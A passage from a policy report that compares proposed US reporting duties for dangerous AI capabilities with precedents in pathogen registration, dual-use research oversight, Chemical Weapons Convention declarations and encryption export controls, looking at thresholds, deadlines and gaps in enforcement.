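States could not fill this gap, because the bill would preempt their rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, including those in California, New York and Illinois. The ban would cover any duty to tell a state about a model's capabilities or test results where the disclosure relates to such risk, so no state could pass its own version of Moran's bill. State attorneys general could instead opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers that break the reporting rules.

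The timing could also leave a gap between state and federal duties. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so state duties would apparently end when the bill became law. Commerce would then have 180 days to set up a way to receive federal incident reports, and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks.

### Early access and automated research

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, from July, would require developers to give the government the model itself. Like the 2023 order, it covers models that perform at a high level on dangerous tasks, but it has no compute threshold. A new board within NIST would determine which abilities count.

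A developer would have to give the NSA's AI security centre access to such a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A developer that broke this rule would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The bill would make the early access under the 2026 executive order compulsory and extend it beyond hacking. But the developer would not have to share its own test results, and could keep an internal model outside the scheme indefinitely. Reporting incidents would remain voluntary.

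Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has focused on the use of AI to develop better AI. In October 2026 it proposed requiring companies to disclose this use to the government, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The group had outlined a similar duty in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which would have companies file confidential quarterly reports with figures that an auditor can check and an account of how far humans still oversee the research. Companies would also report any material change within four business days.

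This would cover a model that does research on its developer's instructions, the obvious case that Moran's word "unprompted" may exclude. It would also reveal dangers that arise before any product exists. But officials may struggle to interpret the figures. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a think-tank report from August 2026, found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. It described the resulting acceleration and risks as less well understood, but still concluded that some preparation was warranted.

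For Halden's weapons result, the proposals would give the government very different information.

| Proposal | What the government receives | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | A report of the result | Day 7 |
| Warner bill | The model and its weights, without the result | Day 39 |
| FRONTIER Act | The company's risk assessment, published with the model | Day 60 |
| August plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation | Reports on AI research, not on weapons | Every quarter |

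### Vague words

Moran's weapons trigger covers abilities that "could" materially enable or accelerate weapons work at a level that "could" pose serious risks. Reasonable people could disagree about each part of that test. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained, without prompting, that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues warn that vagueness can lead companies to report too much, to avoid penalties, or too little, if they fear that a report will fall outside the law's protections. Even a simple scale can mislead, because one official might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another 1,000.

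The cyber trigger will probably cause the most trouble. Any model that programs well can help someone find flaws in important software, so a cautious company might report every model it makes. The weapons trigger is somewhat clearer because it depends on whether the model helps people who could not otherwise do the work. An experiment like Halden's can test this, though it doesn't show how many percentage points count as "material".

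Supporters of the bill can reply that Commerce would have to describe the reportable categories clearly and issue guidelines within 180 days. They can also argue that any precise test Congress wrote into the statute could soon be out of date, and that companies can report doubtful cases without much risk because reports are confidential and companies have some protection against their use. That last argument is persuasive for the companies, but less so for the officials who would have to read the extra reports.

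O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting a method that CISA uses for software flaws. Officials consider factors such as how easy the flaw is to exploit and how many people it could affect, then choose a response such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act". With a version for AI, companies would know which findings need urgent attention. The government and the companies would still have to agree on the threshold for each response.

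### Abilities that grow gradually

A deadline that runs from discovery works best when a capability appears suddenly. O'Brien and colleagues describe a biological design tool that improves with each version. Earlier versions rarely produced a design for a virus that would work in a laboratory, but the share of plausible designs keeps rising. Suppose the share is 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 per cent in five successive versions. The last version would produce plausible designs five times as often as the first, yet the developer could truthfully say that no single version was a breakthrough.

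Commerce could solve part of this problem by setting a fixed threshold. If the threshold were 5 per cent, the developer's seven days to report would begin when it measured 6 per cent in the third version. But the developer would not have to report again as the tool reached 8 and then 10 per cent, unless Commerce treated each increase as "material information" that required a supplemental report.

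Regular reports are better at detecting capabilities that grow slowly. Several of the experts O'Brien and colleagues consulted favoured continuous monitoring, because a government that responds only to sudden jumps may miss a danger that grows in small steps. The quarterly figures that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would show such a trend, and the four-day rule would cover a sudden change between reports. In O'Brien and colleagues' example, other people could build a similar design tool within six to 12 months. Quarterly reports would give officials two to four chances to notice the trend in that time.

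The same approach would suit weapons and hacking capabilities. A developer could report its main test scores every quarter and any large increase within seven days. Officials could then see the trend without having to decide when the capability became dangerous. But companies would have to repeat comparable tests, and experiments with human novices are slow and expensive.

### Staff and investigative power

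The government also needs staff who can understand the reports. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that a coordinating office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle about 67 a year, and some would require checks with several agencies. Moran's bill provides no money for this work.

Eight million dollars is a small sum for the federal government, and Commerce already has some of the expertise at CAISI. But money alone would not be enough, because Moran would let Commerce demand Halden's records without expressly letting it test the model. Officials could check Halden's findings but might be unable to look for anything the company had missed.

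The FRONTIER Act relies more on outsiders. The Under Secretary would have no subpoena power but could order an extra assessment of a very large developer and read the unredacted results. For smaller companies, officials would depend mostly on what those companies and their auditors chose to write. Fees from large developers would cover only the cost of the register.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's plan for federal regulation. The plan reads like a list of duties, but its most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and comparable reports, depend on steps it leaves out. A seven-day deadline would likewise depend on Commerce first defining the capabilities, building a secure system for receiving reports and deciding which agencies should get them. Otherwise, companies could meet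 the deadline and the warnings might still go unread.

### Where the bills stand

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026, and none is known to have passed either chamber. Moran's and Obernolte's are House bills, and Warner's is a Senate bill. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The October plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation is a policy proposal.

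These proposals compete with many other AI bills. Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

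Some safety groups consider reporting duties inadequate on their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, arguing that transparency would keep falling short without binding government safety standards. They called for mandatory independent audits and urged Congress not to give up strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones. This last objection applies especially to the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from requiring reports of dangerous capabilities but would not create a federal duty to report them promptly.

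## Registered pathogens and dual-use research in biosecurity

For more than twenty years, American biologists have had duties triggered by what a pathogen or experiment could do, before any harm occurs. The Federal Select Agent Program, created under a 2002 statute, regulates who may hold certain pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register with the government even just to store anthrax. Separate policies on dual-use research bind institutions as a condition of federal funding, and from 2015 they required many institutions to report experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

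### Registration before possession

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service run the Select Agent Program together. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), the CDC's part of the regulations, lists 36 agents and toxins that threaten people, including Ebola, smallpox and ricin, and eight more that threaten both people and animals. It also covers genetically modified versions of listed agents, and DNA or RNA that can produce infectious forms of the listed viruses. Some toxins are covered only above a set amount, such as 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin.

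An organisation needs a certificate before it possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers one site, named agents and named activities. Everyone must pass a security check by the Attorney General before getting access. Inspectors can arrive without warning. The government can also revoke a registration to protect public health, and the laboratory must then stop work at once. Officials therefore know about the danger before the laboratory has the agent, and they can refuse to issue the certificate.

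Some experiments need a further approval:

- giving an agent resistance to a drug when it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally, if this could make the disease harder to control
- making DNA that carries genes for extremely potent toxins, defined as those that kill half of test animals at less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight
- combining the viruses that cause SARS and Covid-19 in ways that add genes for SARS virulence

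The regulation sets no deadline for the government's answer. Making a virus spread more easily is not on the list.

### When a diagnostic laboratory finds an agent

A hospital laboratory that doesn't know a patient's blood contains plague bacteria can't register before it possesses them. The regulations therefore exempt diagnostic laboratories from registration, provided they report what they find, keep it secure, and soon destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory. The duty to report applies to any person or organisation, registered or not, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance Document for the Completion of APHIS/CDC Form 4*.

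| Event | What the laboratory must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to hold a listed agent | Register | Before possession |
| It plans a restricted experiment | Get approval | Before the experiment |
| It identifies anthrax, Ebola, plague or another agent on a short list of the most dangerous | Report by phone, fax or email, then file a form | Immediately; form within 7 days |
| It identifies any other listed agent in a diagnostic sample | File a form | Within 7 days |
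| It identifies an agent in a sample sent to test its own competence | File a form | Within 90 days of receiving the sample |
| It discovers a theft, loss or release | Notify the government, then file a form | Immediately; form within 7 days |

A laboratory that identified plague on 1 June would have to contact the government that day. By 8 June it would have to file the form and destroy or transfer the sample.

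An incident triggers the duty to report a theft, loss or release. The diagnostic duty is closer to what an AI developer would owe after an alarming test result. In both cases, somebody running tests finds something dangerous that the government doesn't know about, and the deadline runs from the finding. The diagnostic duty applies whether or not a patient is already ill, and it also covers environmental samples. Representative Moran's bill would give AI developers the same seven days to report.

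But the laboratory can tell much more easily than an AI developer whether it has to report, because the regulation names the agents and a sample either contains one or does not. The laboratory does not have to judge whether an agent "materially" raises a risk. It also loses little by reporting, because it does not intend to sell the agent, whereas a developer that reports a dangerous model may have to delay a product.

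Like the 2023 AI order, the diagnostic rule covers only what testers find and does not require anyone to test. Hospitals have a strong reason to test anyway, because doctors need to know what is making a patient ill.

### What an experiment could produce

A list of agents cannot show what a scientist plans to do with them. Two registered laboratories might hold bird flu, one to test a vaccine and the other to find out which mutations would let the virus spread between people. The dual-use policies were meant to identify research of the second kind.

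The first policy, issued in March 2012, set up regular federal reviews of government-funded work on 15 agents and toxins, according to the White House's *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise*. A second policy, issued in 2014 and in force from September 2015, made universities and other research institutions responsible for identifying such work themselves. The U.S. Government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) defines dual use research of concern as research reasonably expected to yield knowledge or products that could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat, with broad consequences, to health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

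Slides from NIH, the National Institutes of Health, which fund much of America's medical research, reduce the policy to three questions. Does the work involve one of the 15 agents, such as highly pathogenic bird flu, anthrax or Ebola? Does it aim to produce one of seven effects? If so, does it meet the definition of dual-use research of concern? The seven effects are:

- making the agent more harmful
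- disrupting immunity or weakening a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, transmissible or easy to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, answers the first two questions and refers any work with a listed agent to a committee of at least five people at the institution. The committee checks the investigator's assessment and decides whether the work meets the definition.

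The institution then has 30 days to notify the agency that funds the work. OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), the White House science office's explanation of the final policy, says that the institution must name the agent and the scientist and explain why the experiment is expected to produce a listed effect. The institution must notify the agency even when the committee decides that a project with a listed agent and a listed effect falls short of the definition. Officials can therefore question that decision, which California cannot easily do when an AI company rates its own risk as low.

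If the work meets the definition, the institution has 90 days from the committee's decision to send the agency a draft plan for reducing the risk, and the agency then has 60 days to approve a final version. If the committee reached its decision on 1 March, the institution would have to give notice by 31 March and send the draft by 30 May, and the agency would have to approve the final version by 29 July. The experiment should not go ahead until the approved plan is in place. The committee then reviews the plan every year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal money.

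### Who falls outside

The dual-use duties depend on federal funding. The 2014 policy covers an American institution if it receives federal money for life sciences research and works with a listed agent, even if private money pays for that project. It covers a foreign institution if federal money supports its work with the listed agents. A company or private institute that takes no federal money for life sciences is outside the policy, although the government "strongly encouraged" such organisations to set up similar reviews.

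Suppose a privately funded company wants to make a pathogen more transmissible. If the pathogen is a select agent, the company must register, because that duty comes from a statute and applies to everyone. If it is not, neither the registration rules nor the dual-use research rules require the company to tell the federal government about the experiment.

### The H5N1 experiments of 2011

Two influenza studies showed why the government wanted to hear about such work early. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011, two NIH-funded teams made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do.

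Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam added a few mutations to the H5N1 bird flu virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could infect animals in neighbouring cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu virus. The ferrets that caught these viruses through the air did not die, and neither study proved that the viruses would spread between people. But both showed that a few mutations could let H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, an ability whose absence had kept it from causing a pandemic.

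NIH had paid for the work, but no dual-use policy yet required anyone to flag it. Fouchier described the results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and that autumn the government asked its biosecurity advisory board to examine both papers. By then the teams had already created the viruses and submitted their manuscripts to *Science* and *Nature*.

The government had few options left. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work, but its advice was not binding. The journals held the papers back during the debate, and in January 2012 flu researchers voluntarily paused similar experiments. The Dutch government had stronger powers and required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the final manuscript abroad. In March the board reviewed revised versions and dropped its objection to publication.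 *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The United States issued its first dual-use policy in March 2012. That June, Patterson (2012), an NIH official, used the H5N1 research as the case study in a talk titled *Dual Use Research of Concern*.

The 2014 policy would have identified both projects before they began, because highly pathogenic bird flu is one of the 15 agents and the teams were deliberately studying transmissibility. With a notice and a draft plan, NIH could have asked for tighter containment, agreed in advance how the team would publish, or refused funding, whereas in late 2011 it mostly had to rely on voluntary cooperation.

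This advantage depends on scientists knowing what they are trying to make. A biologist states the aim of an experiment in a grant application, but an AI developer training a larger general-purpose model may have no particular dangerous ability in mind. The 2014 policy does cover unexpected results, since a scientist must tell the committee as soon as work with a listed agent produces a listed effect. But the institution's 30 days to notify the government start only after the committee finishes its review.

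### The May 2025 order and the policy that followed

In 2024 the Biden administration merged the dual-use policies with separate guidance on pathogens that could cause pandemics. The new policy covered many more agents, including every select agent, and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous.

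The replacement took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026 and came out on 28 July. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

The policy keeps the seven effects almost unchanged but abandons the list of agents. Whatever the biological agent, it bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the effects, if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Federal money could no longer pay for experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Research that only might produce such an effect can go ahead after review by a new independent federal body, which should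 normally answer within 90 days.

Before applying for federal money, scientists must state in writing whether their project falls into either group. If it might, they and their institution's committee send the funding agency an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the project, they also send a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the prohibited effects.

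The policy also covers dangers discovered during research, with a far shorter reporting deadline than the 2014 version. If federally funded work turns out at any point to be possible dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. For example, if a routine test shows that a strain of bird virus has begun to infect human airway cells, and an outbreak could follow, the government should know by the next day, before anyone has fallen ill. The policy does not specify whether the 24 hours run from the test or from when the scientist understands the result. But scientists can be penalised for failing to recognise such a result as well as for failing to report it, with penalties including up to five years without federal life sciences funding.

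Privately funded research remains the main gap. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funds need to report privately funded research of this kind only once a year, and the ban on funding does not stop it. Institutions without federal funds are again "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures and are warned that not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal money. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take further legislation. The policy also generally excludes work done purely on computers, so it would not cover an AI model that designs viruses until somebody proposed to make one of those viruses.

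Much of this was not yet working by early December 2026. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period and keeps flagged projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements, which it is not known to have published.

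*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. That figure doesn't measure how many of the projects were dangerous. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the paused work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen.

### Lists that lag behind science

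Officials can be slow to add a known danger to the select agent list. SARS caused an international epidemic in 2003, but laboratories holding the virus did not have to notify the CDC until December 2012. A single regulation can also be internally inconsistent. Nipah virus is now in the top tier of select agents but is not on the list of agents that laboratories must report immediately, so a laboratory that finds it has seven days to file the form.

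A list also cannot include an organism that nobody has made. The 2026 policy applies to experiments based on what they would create, so it covers "mirror" organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

The government heard this criticism in 2013, when it consulted on the draft of the 2014 policy. One commenter suggested dropping the list and reviewing any research that might produce one of the seven effects. Of the 18 comments on widening the policy, 11 preferred the proposed scope or a narrower one, and eight warned that a wider one would harm research. OSTP replied that this kind of review was new to many institutions, so it would start with a well-defined set of agents and consider expanding the set later.

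The 2026 policy in effect adopts the commenter's idea, and the reaction to it suggests that the earlier caution had some basis. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter rules fear the vague wording will confuse researchers about what the government will fund. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it would discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports that other specialists worry the limits will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

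Officials can answer that the policy excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely, and lets reviewers weigh the value of new vaccines and treatments. This helps with far-fetched cases but does little for a tuberculosis researcher studying drug resistance, who still has to guess how a reviewer will judge the "societal consequences". With a list, the researcher would at least have known whether the bacterium was covered.

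### Researchers who judge their own work

Under both the 2014 and 2026 policies, scientists first assess their own projects. They know the work best, but they also want to do it and may not be trained to think about how others could misuse it. Under the 2013 draft, the committee would have decided whether work with a listed agent might produce one of the effects, but the final policy had the scientist assess this as well. Of 14 comments on the change, nine supported it and four objected that the judgement was subjective or that scientists lacked the expertise.

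Supporters included two institutions that already involved scientists in reviews. They reported that this improved both the reviews and compliance, and showed where people needed training. The committee still checked the scientist's answer, but its members might be the scientist's colleagues, and some commenters doubted that every institution had the necessary expertise.

The 2026 policy adds outside checks. Funding agencies must review the scientists' statements for every proposal, and the new federal body can audit up to 25 per cent of the statements that a project is not potentially dangerous, but it need not audit any. Even at the maximum, a scientist who wrongly declared a project harmless would have a three in four chance of escaping a random audit that year. The stronger deterrent may be financial, because the policy makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act,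 which allows the government to recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly lies to obtain federal money. That law would not deter a scientist who honestly misjudges an experiment, and only a reviewer who looked at the project would catch the mistake.

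## Declarations of chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

To comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member countries, a chemical company mostly needs to know which chemicals it handles and how much of each. Unlike a biologist planning an experiment, it rarely has to judge whether somebody could misuse the result. The company reports its chemicals and their amounts to its own government, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body in The Hague that carries out the treaty. The OPCW can then send inspectors to check.

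Most of the plants that report under the Chemical Weapons Convention are ordinary factories that have never made a chemical weapon. They have to report because much of the chemistry is the same for civilian products and weapons. Phosphorus trichloride, for example, is a raw material for both pesticides and nerve agents, and a plant built to make one phosphorus compound can sometimes switch to another. A government that waited for evidence of harmful intent might learn of the switch too late. The duty to report therefore depends on what a plant makes and in what quantity, regardless of the company's record.

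Article VI of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* lets each country make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, but requires it to open the relevant plants to verification.

### Three schedules and a fourth group

The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use. They include weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, and chemicals one step away from them. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Many are precursors, or ingredients for more dangerous chemicals. Schedule 3 chemicals may have large commercial uses. For example, manufacturers now use phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, to make plastics. A fourth group covers plants that make organic chemicals not on any schedule.

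| Group | Declaration required above (per year) | Inspection possible above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount, except at research and medical laboratories making less than 100 g | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, for most plants | 200 tonnes |

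Two American sources, BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals* and the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), also list the declaration thresholds for the last two groups. NACWC's *Thresholds*, a guide from India's authority for the treaty, lists the inspection thresholds.

Declaration thresholds are lower for more dangerous chemicals. A plant must declare if it makes more than 1 kilogram of BZ, an incapacitating agent, or more than 30 tonnes of phosgene. Training compute is a comparable proxy for AI models, though AI laws mostly set one threshold for every kind of model.

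The rule for the fourth group comes closest to a duty to report a capability, because it covers plants even if they make no chemicals on the schedules. A US regulatory notice, reproduced in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, says the rule aims to identify facilities capable of producing chemical weapons or their precursors. UK government guidance (2016) likewise says these plants are covered because they are versatile.

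But tonnage is a poor measure of how easily a plant can switch products. A plant built to make 5,000 tonnes a year of a single organic chemical might have to declare, while a small pharmaceutical plant that changes products every month and makes 150 tonnes a year in total might not, even if it would be much easier to convert to weapons production.

### Notice before a Schedule 1 facility opens

A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. With limited exceptions, it may make them only at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres.

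To open a new facility of this kind, the country must send the OPCW the facility's location, an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams at least 180 days before operations begin. It must also agree on detailed inspection procedures with the OPCW before the facility starts work. Later changes to the facility require another 180 days' notice.

The exemption for small laboratories applies even to nerve agents, although 100 grams contains many lethal doses. The treaty's limits are much better suited to catching military production than to catching someone who wants enough poison for an assassination.

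### A plant that makes thiodiglycol

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes. It is also a precursor of mustard gas, so it is on Schedule 2, with a declaration threshold of 1 tonne and an inspection threshold of 10 tonnes.

A company that makes thiodiglycol deals with the OPCW through its government. Each member country must apply the treaty's bans to its people and companies through criminal law, and designate a National Authority as its point of contact with the OPCW. In the United States, companies send their declarations to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also drafted the 2024 reporting rule for AI. The government then declares the plants to the OPCW.

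The treaty requires countries to declare each year's activity within 90 days after the year ends. Plans for the next year's Schedule 2 and 3 activity are due 60 days before that year starts, and Schedule 1 plans are due 90 days before. Countries must declare any extra Schedule 2 activity at least five days before it begins. BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals* sets earlier deadlines for American companies to give the government time to process their forms.

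Suppose a company in Ohio plans to make 6 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2026, its first year of production. In May it receives a large order and decides to raise the year's total to 12 tonnes, with the extra production starting on 1 June. It stops making the chemical at the end of the year.

| Declaration | Company to BIS, by | United States to OPCW, by |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to make 6 tonnes in 2026 | 3 September 2025 | 1 November 2025 |
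| Plan to raise the total to 12 tonnes | 17 May 2026 | 27 May 2026 |
| Report of 12 tonnes made in 2026 | 28 February 2027 | 31 March 2027 |

The OPCW therefore learns of the plant two months before production starts. The first declaration must give the plant's precise location, its production capacity, when it expects to produce the chemical, and the chemical's purpose, including any direct exports and the countries that will receive them. Other member countries can ask the OPCW for a list of declared Schedule 2 sites and their chemicals, but the list omits capacities and tonnages.

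The original plan for 6 tonnes requires a declaration, but inspectors can visit only once the plan passes 10 tonnes in May. The company's duties continue after production stops, because both thresholds apply to any of the previous three years. It must declare zero production for 2027 and 2028, and inspectors can visit until the end of 2029. Continuing these duties makes sense because an idle plant may still have the equipment and staff to start again.

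A company can make a good deal of thiodiglycol without declaring it. BIS counts each plant on a site separately, so two neighbouring plants that each make 900 kilograms a year do not have to declare their combined 1.8 tonnes. BIS also does not count thiodiglycol in mixtures weaker than 30 per cent. In one of its examples, a plant stays below the threshold when it processes 800 kilograms of pure thiodiglycol and another 300 kilograms in a 25 per cent mixture. A plant that could make 50 tonnes a year but makes only 900 kilograms does not have to declare either, because capacity does not trigger a declaration, though it is reported in one.

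These rules are at least easy to apply. A company can usually work out from its production records whether it has to declare a plant, and an inspector can repeat the calculation.

### Late and mismatched declarations

By the end of 2024, 80 countries had declared 5,502 facilities, and 5,072 of these were above the thresholds for inspection, according to the OPCW (2025).

Many countries file late. By March 2026, 101 countries had declared their 2024 activity, but only 76 had met the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Belgium was one day late and Kuwait was almost a year late. For 2025 activity, 72 countries filed on time. Countries were more punctual in declaring planned activity. Of the 41 that filed Schedule 2 and 3 declarations for 2026, only Belgium and Türkiye missed the deadline, both by less than a week.

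A late report does little harm if the OPCW already knows about the plant. Undeclared plants are a much greater problem, and these figures can't show how many there are.

Trade records could help to find an undeclared plant, since importing and exporting countries both declare what crosses their borders. But in 2023 the two sides' figures disagreed for 70 per cent (567 of 807) of the transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold. Differences in how countries round figures, date shipments or count mixtures could explain many of these discrepancies. With so many, though, officials would struggle to notice a shipment diverted to make weapons.

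### Adding Novichok to the schedules

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after contact with the same poison. No Novichok agent was on the Convention's schedules of chemicals at the time, although Soviet chemists had developed the agents decades earlier and Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the programme, had revealed its existence in 1992.

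Using Novichok agents as weapons was already illegal, because the Convention bans any toxic chemical made or used as a weapon. The schedules determine what countries must declare and what inspectors look for, and the Convention's annex on chemicals states that they do not define chemical weapons. Before Novichok agents were added to the schedules, a country that made a small amount for defensive research did not have to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical.

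Member countries agreed in November 2019 to add the agents to the treaty's schedules, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. It was the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect in 1997. Two of the new entries cover whole families of related molecules, so a chemist can't escape the list by slightly altering one of them.

Member countries acted faster on Novichok than American officials did on SARS, who took nine years to add it to their list of dangerous pathogens. But the member countries could have acted at any time after Mirzayanov's disclosure. They did so only after an attack, and the duty to declare Novichok began two years after somebody had died.

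### What inspectors add

A declaration contains only what a company and its government decide to write. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, inspectors at a Schedule 2 site check that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals without permission, that its production matches its declaration, and that nobody has diverted its chemicals to weapons. They can examine records, follow the pipes from the storage tanks to the reactors, and have samples tested for undeclared chemicals. The OPCW must choose sites in a way that companies cannot predict and give the country at least 48 hours' notice. An inspection can last up to 96 hours, or longer by agreement.

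The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. At the 2024 rate, visiting every inspectable plant in the two largest groups would take more than 30 years.

| Group | Facilities open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Years to visit all at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
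| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

Eleven of the inspections raised issues that needed further attention. In 108, more than half, the inspectors recommended that future declarations include more information. Three plants were on the inspection list only because of declaration errors. Written notices can evidently be incomplete or wrong even when nobody is hiding a weapons programme, and a government that reads them without inspecting the sites may never discover the problems.

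Inspections have limits too. Only six of the 200 involved sampling and analysis, so the others relied on records and what the inspectors could see. Routine inspections cover only declared sites. A member country can request a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site in another country, but none did in 2024.

Syria shows how long a false or incomplete declaration can go uncorrected. Its declarations covered a weapons programme rather than ordinary industry, and an OPCW team began questioning them in 2014. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) referred to 26 outstanding issues in them. Inspectors could establish that Syria's account had gaps, but the OPCW could learn the programme's full extent only after the government fell in December 2024.

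## Encryption notices under export controls

An American company that sells encryption abroad has duties to the government if the encryption key is long enough, even if nobody has misused the product. Key length is the threshold, just as tonnage determines whether a chemical company must declare a plant.

The duties come from the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Each entry has a code and usually some technical limits, such as a laser's output power. An exporter compares its product with the limits to see whether it needs a licence for a particular country. The United States and 41 other countries agree on much of the list at yearly meetings of the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021).

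Encryption is on the list because foreign governments and criminals can use it to hide their messages from American intelligence. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* says the government controls encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information" and not for any ideas it conveys, so the rule concerns what the software can do, whatever its author intended.

### The key-length line

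The basic entry for encryption covers most products with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits. A symmetric key is a secret number that both scrambles and unscrambles a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A machine that tests a billion keys a second could try every 40-bit key in 18 minutes, every 56-bit key in a little over two years, and every 128-bit key in about 10^22 years.

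Key length is an imperfect proxy for how hard an encrypted message is to read without the key, because a long key gives little protection if the encryption algorithm is weak. The designer chooses the key length, so the company knows before it builds the product whether it will exceed the export-control threshold. AI developers can forecast training compute in a similar way.

More seriously, the threshold no longer separates one product from another, because AES, the standard encryption method in phones, browsers and bank systems, uses keys of at least 128 bits. The American rules also have thresholds at 64 bits, below which companies owe no sales reports, and at 80 bits, above which some network equipment gets closer scrutiny, but AES exceeds both.

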